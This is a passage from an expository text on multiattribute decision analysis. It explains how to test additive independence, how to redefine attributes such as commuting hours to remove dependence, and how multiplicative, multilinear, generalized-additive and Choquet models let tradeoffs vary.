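Keeney used the gamble that Nair had matched with a 67 per cent chance to decide between an additive and a multiplicative utility function. Under an additive function, the utilities of having each attribute alone at its best must sum to one. Nair's answer set the utility for retained earnings at 0.67, and his tradeoffs fixed the other nine in proportion, giving a total of 4.505. For the total to be one, he would have had to answer about 15 per cent, too large a difference to be a plausible error, so an additive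 utility function was ruled out. His tradeoffs among sure outcomes were still stable enough for an additive value function. The committee explained the high total by saying that a firm with high retained earnings can use them to meet its other goals, so it has less need to do well on everything at once.

Gambles over ten attributes at once are hard to think about. Delquié and Luo (1997), in *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility*, show that two tradeoff judgments can establish whether a multiplicative function is additive, however many attributes it has. For example, suppose the client considers a middle level of attribute 1 as good as an even chance of its best or worst level. The analyst asks how much attribute 2 would have to improve from its worst level to make up for a fall in attribute 1 from the middle to the worst, and then for a fall from the best to the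 middle. The two falls are equally large in utility, so if the function is additive, the two answers must be the same.

In the multiplicative function, let k₁ be the utility of having only attribute 1 at its best, and let k be the interaction constant, which is zero when the function is additive. If the client's two answers, given with all the other attributes at their worst, are y and z on the utility scale for attribute 2, then z = y / (1 + kk₁/2). The answers are equal only when k is zero. The client never has to consider a gamble on more than one attribute.

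### Software that works out the consequences

Once the analyst knows which independence conditions hold, they can deduce the simplest utility function those conditions allow. Wellman (1985), in *Reasoning About Preference Models*, automated this step with a program called the Utility Reasoning Package. The user enters statements such as "preferences over gambles on these attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the rest". The program then applies a library of theorems from the decision-analysis literature to derive the form of the utility function. When different groups of attributes satisfy different conditions, it can build a hierarchy of nested functions.

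Wellman also gave the program some ready-made independence conditions for medical decisions. These save effort, but a condition that is reasonable for most patients may be wrong for a particular one. The program does not test the conditions, so someone still has to check them with the patient.

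## Redefining attributes so that independence holds

When a client's tradeoffs fail the independence check, analysts usually question the attributes before they abandon the additive model, because a different list might describe the same options without the dependence. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, points out that criteria do not "exist" in the world, so decision-makers have to discuss and agree on them. He gives two responses to a failed check, which are to restructure the model or to use a non-additive one. Restructuring means redefining, merging, adding or removing attributes so that independence holds.

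Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives*, recommended finding out what causes a dependence before modelling it. The analyst then divides the attributes into components, or transforms them into another set with less dependence. This makes a utility function easier to construct, because the analyst can use the standard independence conditions. Von Winterfeldt took a similar view in a 1980 article on structuring decision problems, judging a description of a problem by whether it helps with the modelling, questioning and calculation that follow.

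Von Winterfeldt and Edwards later divided structuring into three steps. The analyst identifies the problem, selects an analytical approach and then develops a detailed structure. In *Structuring decision problems*, von Winterfeldt and Fasolo (2009) re-examined these steps through a study of policies on electromagnetic fields. Redefining attributes belongs to the third step, so a failed independence check need not mean that the analyst misunderstood the problem.

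### Repairing the job example

The job seeker would give up $4,000 a year to halve a 60-minute commute if the job had no remote days, but only $800 if it had four a week. This example assumes 230 working days a year.

| | No remote days | Four remote days a week |
|---|---|---|
| Days in the office | 230 | 46 |
| Hours of travel with a 60-minute trip | 460 | 92 |
| Hours of travel with a 30-minute trip | 230 | 46 |
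| Hours saved | 230 | 46 |
| Salary given up | $4,000 | $800 |
| Salary given up per hour saved | $17.39 | $17.39 |

In both cases, the job seeker would give up the same amount of salary to avoid an hour of commuting. If the analyst replaces trip length and remote days with annual commuting hours, the dependence disappears, and salary minus $17.39 per commuting hour ranks the jobs correctly. With no remote days, the $60,000 job with the long trip and the $56,000 job with the short trip both come to $52,000. With four remote days, the $60,000 job with the long trip and the $59,200 job with the short trip both come to $58,400.

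This redefinition assumes that remote days have no value beyond the travel they save. To test this, the analyst can offer two jobs with the same salary and the same 92 hours of travel a year, one with a 60-minute trip each way and four remote days a week, the other with a 12-minute trip each way and no remote days. If the assumption holds, the job seeker will be indifferent. Someone who enjoys working at home will prefer the first job, and someone who finds two hours of travel in one day more tiring than 24 minutes on each of five days may prefer the second.

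Suppose working at home four days a week is worth an extra $1,000 a year to the job seeker. The analyst can then add remote days back as a separate attribute. The model stays additive as long as that $1,000 does not depend on salary or commuting hours. But the job seeker has to judge remote days with commuting hours held fixed, or the model will count the saved travel time twice.

An hour need not be worth the same amount to everyone. If the shorter trip were worth only $500 with four remote days, the rate would fall to about $10.87 an hour. An additive model could still fit if it used a curve in which an hour is worth less to people who travel little. But that fit would support the repair less strongly, because only two attributes are left and a flexible curve can fit a few answers about them whether or not the explanation is right.

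### Finding the cause

The job seeker cared about trip length and remote days because they affected total travel time. In his later work, Keeney called goals like these means objectives, and the ends they serve fundamental objectives. The worth of a means often depends on what else affects the same end. For example, most people care about cutting the phosphorus that runs into a lake because phosphorus feeds algae, so the cut may be worth less in a lake that a river flushes every month than in one where the water stays for years. If the analyst scores the amount of algae instead, a biologist can predict how phosphorus and flushing together affect it, and the client only has to judge what clearer water is worth.

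In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues looked for means objectives in a completed study of wastewater planning near Zurich. They drew a network showing which of its 19 objectives led to others, and found three that might be means: good management, enough drainage capacity and few structural failures. They did not recommend simply deleting these, because a means can matter in more than one way. A collapsed sewer can make people ill, which the study already counted, but it can also block a street. A means can also be easier to measure than the end it serves.

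A person could keep asking why something matters indefinitely. People want shorter commutes so they can sleep or see their families, and they want those things so they can live well. According to a LessWrong summary of Keeney's book *Value Focused Thinking*, his rule for matching objectives to a decision is that the options should include everything the person could do to affect the objective. For choosing a job, commuting hours are a much better fit than "a good life", which is too broad because moving house or making friends would also affect it.

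Two attributes may also overlap. Morton's example is a house buyer who wants a park and a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about either once the other is there. Suppose the buyer would pay £10,000 more for a house near one of them, and £11,000 more for a house near both, than for a house near neither. A pool is then worth £10,000 without a park and £1,000 with one. Morton replaces the two attributes with a more fundamental one, facilities for exercise. In this example it has three levels (neither, one or both), worth £0, £10,000 and £11,000.

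Objectives can be correlated without overlapping. In the Zurich study, 15 of the 153 correlations between objectives exceeded 0.8. For example, plans that took up little private space also scored well on avoiding illness from direct contact with wastewater. These goals are different, but both depend on whether households have their own treatment units, which need room and can infect careless owners. Marttunen and colleagues therefore treat a high correlation as a reason to look more closely. The correlation describes the plans on offer, and a client's tradeoffs between the two goals may still be stable.

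Sometimes the analyst has to split an attribute. A tenant might want to live close to the city centre if a flat has soundproof windows but further out if it does not. Distance from the centre combines two things the tenant cares about, travel time and noise. If the analyst scores travel time and the noise inside the flat instead of distance, the tenant can prefer less of each regardless of the level of the other, and the windows matter only because they reduce the noise.

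A missing attribute can have the same effect. Morton imagines that he would welcome extra space in a cheap house, where he could afford to give parties, but not in an expensive one, where it would only mean more cleaning. His preference for space reverses with the price because the list of attributes lacks entertaining and housework. If the analyst adds both and replaces price with the money left for everything else, Morton can always want more parties, less cleaning and more money.

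Such gaps are common in personal decisions. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) report in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* that people often fail to name up to half of the objectives they later call important. Morton and Fasolo see this as support for prompting clients with a general checklist. Marttunen and colleagues note that public decisions tend to have the opposite problem, because each stakeholder group wants its own concerns on the list. An analyst may therefore find more missing attributes when advising one person and more overlapping ones when advising a public agency.

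A minimum standard can also make attributes look dependent. Suppose a parent has to pick up a child by 6:00. If work ends at 4:00, a 30-minute trip is worth $4,000 more than a 60-minute one. If work ends at 5:15, the shorter trip seems worth almost any sum, because the longer one makes the parent late. As with a veto on unsafe water, the analyst can exclude every job that misses the deadline and use an additive model to compare the rest.

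Treating the deadline as absolute is right only if no salary would make up for being late. If a parent would pay a sitter $3,000 a year to cover the late hours, the analyst should keep the late job on the list and subtract $3,000 from its salary, because ruling that job out could eliminate the parent's best offer.

### Real objectives or a hidden dependence

Annual commuting hours equal trip length times the number of trips, so the two old attributes still interact within the new one. The redefinition is useful because this interaction is a matter of fact. The number of trips follows from the calendar, and the client only has to judge what an hour is worth.

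Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are also a product, of years lived and a health score, but the health score is a value judgment. An analyst could treat QALYs as a single attribute and add a term for cost. The model would then be additive in QALYs and cost, but the analyst would still be assuming that health and length of life multiply, and would need to test that separately. Morton presents the QALY as a model for attributes that interact rather than as a way to remove the interaction.

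An analyst can also invent an explanation that fits. The disk-drive buyer would pay $20 for speed on a small drive and $60 on a large one. If the buyer opened three times as many files on the large drive, speed would save three times as much waiting, and each hour saved would be worth the same on both drives. But the analyst would have chosen the factor of three to match the buyer's answers. The commuting repair has better support because its ratio of 230 days in the office to 46 comes from the calendar, not from what the job seeker would pay. To defend the waiting-time explanation, the analyst would need to find out how many files the buyer actually opens.

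Merging attributes into a single score makes sense only if they are preferentially independent, as a set, of the remaining attributes. For a single exercise score, the buyer's ranking of the combinations of park and pool must not depend on anything else about the house. If a garden made a park less useful but didn't affect the usefulness of a pool, the score would have to include the garden too. Merging trip length and remote days works because they meet this condition.

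Some decision-makers, such as buyers in an auction, must work with a fixed list of attributes. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* describes an approach for them. The decision-maker names the objectives behind the attributes, builds models that predict how well each option meets those objectives, and then expresses preferences over the objectives. The buyer can then evaluate something like waiting time while the contracts keep their original terms. This requires a model for each objective as well as a model of preferences, so prediction errors can also distort the ranking.

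### What merging costs

A merged attribute can become too complicated to judge. Deutsch and Malmborg (1982) give an example with eight attributes. Attribute 2 interacts with 3, 3 with 1, 1 with 5, and 5 with 4, while 6 and 7 interact only with each other. Putting every interacting pair in the same group places attributes 1 through 5 in one group, 6 and 7 in another, and 8 by itself.

The three groups could satisfy independence, but Deutsch and Malmborg doubt that anyone could sensibly rank options on five dimensions at once. With three levels per attribute, the largest group has 243 combinations to judge, compared with 15 levels if its attributes were judged separately. They suggest letting the groups overlap, with attributes 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 1, 4 and 5 in another. Each group then has 27 combinations, but the score is no longer a plain sum.

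Even a small merger can make judgments harder. Marttunen and colleagues warn that a broad objective may cover too many things to measure together, making it difficult to score the options and set the weights. Outsiders may find the result less transparent, and stakeholders may object when their concern no longer appears on the list. People also tend to give a merged objective less weight than they would give its parts separately, just as they tend to give an attribute more weight when it is split. Merging park and pool could therefore correct the interaction but still leave exercise with too little weight.

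These drawbacks are greater when the client has to rate the new attribute, as with "character" or "exercise", than when the analyst can calculate it, as with commuting hours. To give a rating, the client must combine the attribute's parts mentally for every option. The analyst may never see how the client did this, or notice if the method changed from one option to the next.

### Fairness and balance

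At Woodward-Clyde, Keeney and Nair found that the value of a pay rise for one group of staff depended on what the other groups received, so they went back to a single attribute for base pay. This removed the dependence from the model, but the concern for fairness behind it remained. If the three groups are equally large and the single attribute is the average rise, a 4 per cent rise for every group scores the same as 12 per cent for one group and nothing for the other two.

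The analyst could add a second attribute, the gap between the largest and the smallest rise. A sum of terms for the average and the gap would favour the equal rises. But the gap may not capture what people mean by fairness. Rises of 8, 2 and 2 per cent have the same average and gap as rises of 6, 6 and 0, yet a committee might well care whether one group is put ahead or one is left behind. Adding further measures of inequality would bring more of the committee's view into the model, but the committee would have more weights to judge.

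An analyst can easily accommodate a preference for balance when the attributes have a common measure. Von Winterfeldt's participants preferred a coin toss that paid either gasoline or beef to one that paid both or nothing. If each gallon and each pound is worth a dollar, the balanced toss pays the equivalent of $16 or $5, and the unbalanced one pays $21 or nothing. Both average $10.50, but the balanced toss is less risky. If the analyst merges the goods into one attribute, their total worth, the preference for balance becomes ordinary caution about money.

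Fish and insects in a river have no such common price. An expert who refuses to let thriving insects make up for dying fish might accept two new attributes, the average state of the two groups and the state of whichever is worse. A weighted sum of these can express the expert's preference for balance. But both attributes are calculated from the same two scores, so the sum is still a non-additive function of fish and insects. The analyst has expressed the dependence in a different form and still has to justify the weight on the worse group.

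Smith and Dyer suggest that analysts could also redefine attributes to make difference independence hold, much as Keeney did for additive independence. Their own formula for the value of a life, q × l^0.5 × u(c), shows that this may leave few attributes to add. Merging quality (q) and length of life (l) gives one attribute, q × l^0.5, but its value is still multiplied by that of consumption (c). Merging all three solves the problem only by leaving a single attribute. Ranking sure outcomes requires no merger, because in this example the tradeoff between any two attributes does not depend on the level of the third.

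### Evidence on how often it works

In his 1981 article, Keeney offers attributes with "a lesser degree of preference dependence" rather than full independence. In his work at Woodward-Clyde, he and Nair removed one of two dependences by restructuring and accepted the other as small enough to ignore. These few results come from a single firm, where Keeney was testing his own approach, so they are weak evidence of how often other analysts would succeed.

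Research on structuring has focused on other questions, such as how many objectives people can name and how the arrangement of those objectives affects their weights. Borcherding and von Winterfeldt wrote in 1988 that structuring was "still largely an art", and Morton and Fasolo saw no significant change two decades later.

Marttunen and colleagues tested whether a shorter list of objectives would have changed the advice in the Zurich study. They removed six objectives and recalculated the results for all ten stakeholders. The top two plans changed places for one stakeholder, and the third and fourth changed places for two others. For the remaining seven, the top three plans kept their order. This suggests that analysts can sometimes shorten a list without much effect, but the correlations between objectives in this study made that result more likely. Positive correlations above 0.4 occurred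 in 59 pairs of objectives and negative correlations of that size in only 20, so plans that scored well on the removed objectives often scored well on others too. The stakeholders took no part in the new analysis, so it could not show whether their tradeoffs were more stable with the shorter list.

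## Models that let tradeoffs vary

If a client's tradeoffs fail the independence check and nobody can find better attributes, Morton's other option is a non-additive model, which keeps the attributes but changes the rule that combines them. A buyer in an auction may have no other choice because they cannot redefine the contract terms. Non-additive rules differ in which interactions they allow, and the one analysts know best does not let tradeoffs vary.

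### The multiplicative model

The multiplicative utility function is the usual first step away from addition. Keeney used it at Woodward-Clyde, and the Health Utilities Index is built on it. Its formula is

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ).

Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of attribute i to 1 at the best. The constant kᵢ is the utility of having attribute i at its best and every other attribute at its worst. The analyst elicits the curves uᵢ and the constants kᵢ. The kᵢ then determine the interaction constant k, because u must equal 1 when every attribute is at its best.

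Suppose there are two attributes, with k₁ = 0.4 and k₂ = 0.3. Setting u, u₁ and u₂ to 1 gives

1 + k = (1 + 0.4k)(1 + 0.3k) = 1 + 0.7k + 0.12k².

This simplifies to 0.3k = 0.12k², so k is 2.5. (Zero also solves the equation, but it corresponds to the additive model, which requires k₁ and k₂ to sum to one.) Multiplying out the original formula gives u = 0.4u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.3u₁u₂.

Someone with this function prefers to have both attributes good together. A coin toss between both attributes at their best and both at their worst has an expected utility of 0.5, while a toss between only the first at its best and only the second at its best has 0.35. Most people have this kind of preference for left and right shoes. If the constants sum to more than one, k is negative and the preference reverses. With constants of 0.7 and 0.6, for example, k is about −0.71 and the second toss has the higher expected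 utility, 0.65 against 0.5. Most of von Winterfeldt's participants preferred the second kind of toss when the attributes were gasoline and beef.

For sure outcomes, the model is less flexible than it looks. If k is positive, taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln(1 + ku) = ln(1 + kk₁u₁) + … + ln(1 + kkₙuₙ).

The left side rises with u, so it ranks sure outcomes in the same order as u. The right side is a sum of terms, each depending on one attribute, so it is an additive value function. If k is negative, 1 + ku falls as u rises, and the same argument works with a minus sign in front of every logarithm. Either way, the tradeoff between two attributes cannot depend on a third, just as in Smith and Dyer's formula for the value of a life.

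*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) lists the additive and multiplicative models as the two main models that satisfy preferential independence.

The multiplicative model therefore suits someone like Nair, whose tradeoffs were stable but whose answers about gambles ruled out an additive utility function. It does not help the job seeker, because how much they would give up for a shorter commute depends on the number of remote days. Switching from adding to multiplying in that case changes how the model represents the client's attitude to risk but does not correct the mistake about tradeoffs.

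### A separate constant for each interaction

In the multiplicative model, a single constant governs every interaction, so if two attributes interact, all of them do. The multilinear model gives each combination of attributes its own constant. For three attributes it is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

The disk-drive buyer needs this freedom. Let s be 1 for a large drive, f be 1 for a fast one and p be the price. The buyer's worth minus price is then

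100 + 80s + 20f + 40sf − p.

Size and speed interact, but neither interacts with price. The buyer will pay 20 + 40s dollars for speed, which is $20 on a small drive and $60 on a large one. A multiplicative function can't have this pattern, because it would make price interact with the other two attributes as well.

Bacchus and Grove (2013) explain in *Graphical models for preference and utility* that the multilinear form holds when each single attribute is utility independent of all the others. The multiplicative form requires every set of attributes to be utility independent of the rest. A client who fails the check on pairs may well satisfy the weaker condition, since someone can always want more speed, and feel the same about gambles on speed, even though how much they would give up for it varies.

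The extra constants come from questions about extreme outcomes. To find k₁₂, the analyst asks for the utility of an outcome with the first two attributes at their best and the rest at their worst, then subtracts k₁ and k₂. This is manageable for three attributes, but ten attributes have 1,023 constants, most of them for combinations that are hard to picture. In practice researchers keep the products of pairs and drop the products of three or more attributes. The jam and forest surveys, for example, included a term such as β₁₂AB in the score of each option.

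### Overlapping groups of attributes

Another way to save effort is to decide which attributes interact and leave those free to do so in any way. Generalized additive independence, which Fishburn introduced in 1967 under another name, allows a function of the form

u(x) = f₁(x in group 1) + f₂(x in group 2) + … + f_g(x in group g).

Each term depends only on the attributes in its group, and an attribute may belong to several groups. The model is additive if every group has one attribute, and it places no restrictions on preferences if a single group contains all the attributes. The disk-drive buyer needs one group for size and speed and another for price. Unlike a multilinear model, this model can also describe the diner who wants red wine with beef and white with fish, because it allows the ranking of wines to reverse.

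Engel and Wellman give a small example with three yes-or-no attributes, here called A, B and C. The buyer values the combinations as follows.

| | Neither A nor C | A only | C only | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without B | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| With B | 2 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

A adds 5 without B and 4 with it, whether or not C is present. C adds 3 without B and 5 with it, whether or not A is present. A and C each interact with B but not with each other, so two overlapping groups are enough, one with A and B and one with B and C. To value any combination, the analyst adds its value with C removed to its value with A removed, then subtracts the value of B alone if B is present, because both values include it. For all three together, that gives 6 + 7 − 2 = 11.

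Tradeoffs vary in this model. The buyer prefers A to C by 5 to 3 without B, but prefers C to A by 7 to 6 with B. No additive value function can produce both rankings.

### Reading the groups off a graph

Bacchus and Grove, who named generalized additive independence, showed how to find the groups from simpler judgments about two attributes at a time. The analyst draws a point for each attribute, then considers each pair with the others fixed. If the client cares only about the separate probabilities of the two attributes, and not about whether their good levels occur together, the analyst leaves their points unconnected. Otherwise the analyst connects them with a line.

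The groups are the maximal cliques of the graph. A clique is a set of points that are all connected to one another, and it is maximal if no other point can be added. In the example, lines connect A to B and B to C, so the maximal cliques are the two groups found above. Bacchus and Grove proved that the utility function is a sum of one term for each maximal clique, and that every utility function has a graph that captures all of its independence of this kind.

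The groups also make gambles easier to evaluate. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the expected utilities of the terms, so the analyst needs the probability of each combination of attribute levels within a group, but not the probability of every complete outcome.

This method relies on gambles, which an auction buyer may have no reason to think about. Engel and Wellman therefore replaced them with willingness to pay. They draw no line between two attributes if the amount the buyer would pay to change one does not depend on the other, for any fixed levels of the rest. They call this property conditional difference independence and prove that the maximal cliques again give the groups. For example, an analyst might ask how much more a buyer would pay for a three-year warranty than for a one-year warranty, first on a drive with a low quality rating and then on one with a high rating.

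For the hard-drive contract with ten attributes, they suggest the following lines:

- Quality, warranty and volume all interact, because a warranty matters more on a poor drive, and larger drives fail more often.
- The supplier's ranking interacts with the warranty and with the insurance against a deal that falls through.
- Delivery time, insurance and payment date all interact, since a later delivery calls for better insurance and a later payment reduces the need for it.
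- Volume interacts with rotation speed and transfer rate.

Compatibility with existing equipment forms its own group. The resulting groups need fewer than 200 numbers, compared with 38 for an additive model and 437,400 for valuing every contract separately. Engel and Wellman worked out the interactions between attributes by reasoning, not by eliciting them from a buyer, so the reduction shows what the method can achieve if a real buyer's preferences have equally few interactions.

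They use the groups to set prices in an auction. The auction has a price for each combination within a group, rather than a separate price for each warranty and each quality rating. Suppose a buyer wants either a large, fast drive or a small, slow one. With separate prices for size and speed, the buyer could bid for both and end up with a large, slow drive. Prices for combinations of size and speed prevent this. In simulations, such auctions usually produced more surplus than ones that approximated the same preferences with an additive function.

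The graph can make preferences look more complicated than they are. Bacchus and Grove give the example f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z), in which each term depends on only two attributes. The graph connects every attribute to every other, so it shows one group of three. With three levels per attribute, that group needs 27 numbers, although the three pairs need only 19. An analyst could test for the simpler form by asking whether the client is indifferent between gambles that have matching probabilities for every pair of attributes, but Bacchus and Grove think it is probably unreasonable to expect an analyst to discover the form that way.

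The graph of a multiplicative utility function also has a line between every pair of attributes, even though one constant accounts for all the interactions and no tradeoff varies. A graph with many lines is therefore not evidence that tradeoffs vary, and an analyst who finds one should run the basic check before building a large model.

### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral gives a weight to each attribute and to every group of attributes. Grabisch and Labreuche motivate it with a school that cares mostly about science. The school prefers a student who is good at physics to one who is good at languages when both are weak in mathematics, but prefers the one who is good at languages when both are strong in mathematics.

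| | Mathematics | Physics | Languages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 40 | 90 | 60 | 73 |
| Second student | 40 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Third student | 80 | 90 | 60 | 77 |
| Fourth student | 80 | 60 | 90 | 82 |

The last two students have the same marks in physics and languages as the first two, and only mathematics differs. The reversal therefore violates preferential independence.

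To calculate the score, put a student's marks in order, x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ x₍₃₎. The Choquet integral is

x₍₁₎ + (x₍₂₎ − x₍₁₎) × μ(top two subjects) + (x₍₃₎ − x₍₂₎) × μ(top subject),

where μ is the weight of a group of subjects. The scores in the table come from one set of weights that reproduces the school's preferences: 0.4 for languages, 0.5 for either science alone, 0.6 for the two sciences together, and 0.9 for languages with one science. The first student has at least 40 in everything, another 20 points in physics and languages, and a further 30 in physics, which gives 40 + 20 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.5 = 73.

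The two sciences together weigh little more than one of them, so a student who is already strong in mathematics gains little from physics. With these weights the formula is the same as

0.4 × languages + 0.1 × mathematics + 0.1 × physics + 0.4 × the better of the two sciences.

The score is an ordinary weighted sum as long as the order of a student's marks stays the same, but the weights change when the mark in one subject overtakes the mark in another. Birnbaum's model of the vaccine ratings worked in a similar way, moving weight from a vaccine's best attribute to its worst.

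Unlike the multiplicative model, a Choquet integral with non-additive weights cannot rank options as an additive model would if at least three attributes matter and their scales overlap over some range. Murofushi (1996), in *Choquet integral models and the multiattribute utility theory*, proved that under these conditions, mutual preferential independence holds exactly when the weight of every group of attributes is the sum of its members' weights. With any other weights, some tradeoff depends on a third attribute. With only two attributes that both always matter, independence holds whatever the weights.

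The integral requires a common scale because its formula depends on whether, for example, a student's physics mark is higher than the language mark. That is easy to tell when both are out of 100. For a flat, the client would have to say whether a rent of €900 is better or worse, as rents go, than a ten-kilometre commute, as commutes go. An additive model doesn't need this comparison, because its weights only have to convert changes in one attribute into changes in another. Grabisch and Labreuche name the need for a common scale as the main drawback of the approach. Murofushi's examples of earlier work with this type of integral include studies of attitudes to nuclear energy and judgments of printed colour images, where people can rate every attribute on the same scale.

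Analysts can limit the weights to single attributes and pairs. *CHOQOLATE*, a 2026 paper on neural networks, uses this version, in a form that earlier researchers developed:

C(u) = Σ aⱼuⱼ + Σ [bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + cⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ)].

The second sum covers every pair, and the coefficients are nonnegative and add up to one. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) explains that a minimum represents complements, because it is large only when both attributes are good, and a maximum represents substitutes, because it is large when either is good. The only pair term in the school's formula is the maximum of mathematics and physics.

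### Bonuses and penalties for pairs

The most direct repair to an additive model is to keep it and add a correction for each pair that interacts. Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria*, write the value of an option as

U = Σ uⱼ + Σ bonusⱼₖ − Σ penaltyⱼₖ,

where a bonus or penalty depends on the levels of both attributes in the pair. For the disk-drive buyer, the bonus is the extra $40 that a drive is worth if it is both large and fast. The attributes need no common scale, since each correction is already in units of total value.

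Liu and colleagues require that a bonus or penalty not shrink when either attribute improves, and that a penalty never be so large that an improvement lowers the total. To keep the second condition manageable, they let each attribute interact with at most one other. This limit would suit the disk drives but not the hard-drive contract, where volume alone interacts with four attributes.

Their example of when to use a correction is a penalty for computers with both many processor cores and a high clock speed. This penalty is right only if a buyer who already has many cores would pay less for speed. They justify it instead by saying that the two usually come together, which is a fact about the computers on sale, just as visitors and traffic came together in Edwards's coastal developments.

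### How many numbers each model needs

If an option has ten attributes with three levels each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. An additive model needs 21 numbers: one for the option with every attribute at its worst level, and two per attribute for how much the middle and best levels add.

A model needs four more numbers to let one pair of attributes interact freely, because each of the two better levels of one attribute can occur with each of the two better levels of the other. A multilinear product needs only one number per pair, on the assumption that the interaction follows the same utility curves as the individual attributes.

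| Model | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Additive | 21 |
| Multiplicative | 22 |
| Additive, with one interacting pair | 25 |
| Additive, with five interacting pairs | 41 |
| Choquet integral with weights for pairs only | 66 |
| Additive, with all 45 pairs interacting | 201 |
| Multilinear, or Choquet with a weight for every group | 1,034 |
| A separate value for every combination | 59,049 |

The counts for the Choquet integral assume that every attribute's scale runs from 0 to 1. All the counts include the overall scale's zero point and unit, which the analyst can choose freely.

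How much larger a model must be to let tradeoffs vary depends mostly on the number of interactions. If an independence check finds one or two, the model grows by one-fifth or two-fifths. A multiplicative model grows even less because it adds only one number, but that number cannot make a tradeoff vary.

Fitting the model with software takes more work than the number of parameters suggests. Improving an attribute should never lower an option's value, and checking this in an additive model takes 20 checks, one for each step up in level. When all pairs interact, the effect of a step depends on the levels of the other nine attributes. The software then has to check each of the 20 steps at all 19,683 combinations of those levels, for a total of 393,660 checks.

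Grabisch and Labreuche proved that if a model has terms only for single attributes and pairs of attributes, and its value never falls when an attribute improves, one can always rewrite it so that no term's value falls either. The software can therefore impose the condition on each term separately, which takes 560 checks in this example. With ten attributes at five levels each, this reduces the number of checks from 78,125,000 to 1,840.

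### Asking about one group at a time

The first objection to these models is that people cannot answer the questions. An analyst using an additive model can ask about commuting alone, but a term in a model with overlapping groups has no meaning of its own. Engel and Wellman's example includes the groups AB and BC. Whenever B is present, the analyst could add 10 to the first term and subtract 10 from the second. Every total would stay the same, but the term for B and C together would change from 5 to −5, so it makes no sense to ask the client how much that term is worth.

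*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) solves this by fixing a few other attributes. To ask about B and C, the analyst sets A to a default level, because A shares a group with B. The client then compares either combinations of B and C or gambles over those combinations. Attributes that share no group with B or C cannot affect the answer, so the analyst need not mention them. The analyst asks about complete options only at the end, to put the groups on one scale, with at most two such questions per group.

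One test of this approach used a car rental model with 26 attributes and nearly 62 billion possible cars. The model had 13 groups of at most five attributes each, and 378 parameters. A program chose yes-or-no questions by how much each answer was likely to improve the final choice. After 50 questions, it had cut the loss from choosing the wrong car by at least half. Random questions cut that loss by at most a fifth, even after 100.

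The simulated customers in this test never tired or contradicted themselves, and the program already knew the groups and the scale. The result shows that a good choice does not require all 378 numbers, but the test did not examine whether a person could answer 50 questions about gambles over rental cars. Braziunas and Boutilier also say that analysts still need a method for finding the groups.

### Can the client understand the model?

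The hydraulic engineer in the Swiss river study kept to averages because they are transparent. An additive model lets a client see what each attribute contributes and object if a number looks wrong. Models with interactions make this harder, and researchers disagree about how much. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) presents a standard way of writing models with overlapping groups of attributes and argues that every parameter in it has a sound interpretation.

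Grabisch and Labreuche reply that the terms built from those parameters can still mislead. They take the function x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂), which never falls when an attribute improves. In the standard form, its term for the first two attributes is −min(x₁, x₂), so improving both seems to count against an option. The form also depends on the order in which the analyst lists the groups. Both sides have a point. The client supplies each number in answer to a clear question, but the analyst then adds and subtracts those numbers, and the client should not be asked to approve the result term by term. For models with pairs, Grabisch and Labreuche's own theorem offers a better display, since it guarantees a version in which every term rises with the attributes in it.

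Summaries of importance can hide the interaction that the model was meant to represent. *CHOQOLATE* gives a simple formula for an attribute's Shapley value, which measures its overall contribution. The formula adds the attribute's own coefficient to half the coefficients of the pairs that include it. For physics in the school's formula, that is 0.1 + 0.4/2 = 0.3. But no student gains 0.3 from an extra mark in physics, because the mark adds 0.5 if their physics is better than their mathematics and 0.1 if their mathematics is better. A client would learn more from the sentence "we count the better of the two sciences most" than from the three Shapley values.

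### Too many models for the data

The hardest objection to answer is that several models may fit a few judgments equally well. For example, Liu and colleagues studied how Poland's science ministry had sorted 993 research units into four classes, using scores for scientific activity, scientific potential, material effects and other effects. They fitted three value functions to these decisions, one without interactions and two with them. The two with interactions differed only in whether a correction used the product of two scores or the smaller of them.

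For the 282 units in the humanities and social sciences, the product version gave penalties for activity combined with material effects and for potential combined with other effects. The minimum version gave a bonus for activity combined with other effects and a penalty for potential combined with material effects, so the two versions had no interacting pair in common. At their best, they classified unseen units with 96.0 and 95.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.6 per cent for the version with no interactions. The data were not enough to determine which attributes the ministry treats as complements or substitutes, or whether it treats any that way.

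Interactions helped more elsewhere. With the best settings for each model, the product version was more accurate by about 2.5 percentage points in the exact sciences and engineering and by 1.6 points in the life sciences. It made almost no difference in the remaining two fields. Adding interactions can therefore improve prediction even when it is unclear which interactions are real.

One approach is to include only the interactions needed to account for a person's stated preferences. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022), in *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, describe someone who values four items at 1, 2, 3 and 4 but loses 10 if the first three come together. A model with terms for every item, pair and trio would need 14 numbers. Their model needs five, one for each item and one for that trio.

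Their method also makes no prediction when there is too little evidence for all the simplest models that fit a person's answers to agree. Suppose a person has only ranked the four items individually, from first (least liked) to fourth. The values 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. Under the first set, the first and fourth items together are worth more than the second and third, by 6 to 5. Under the second set, they are worth less, by 6 to 7, so the method doesn't predict which pair the person prefers. An analyst could ask the client about the comparisons that the method leaves unpredicted.

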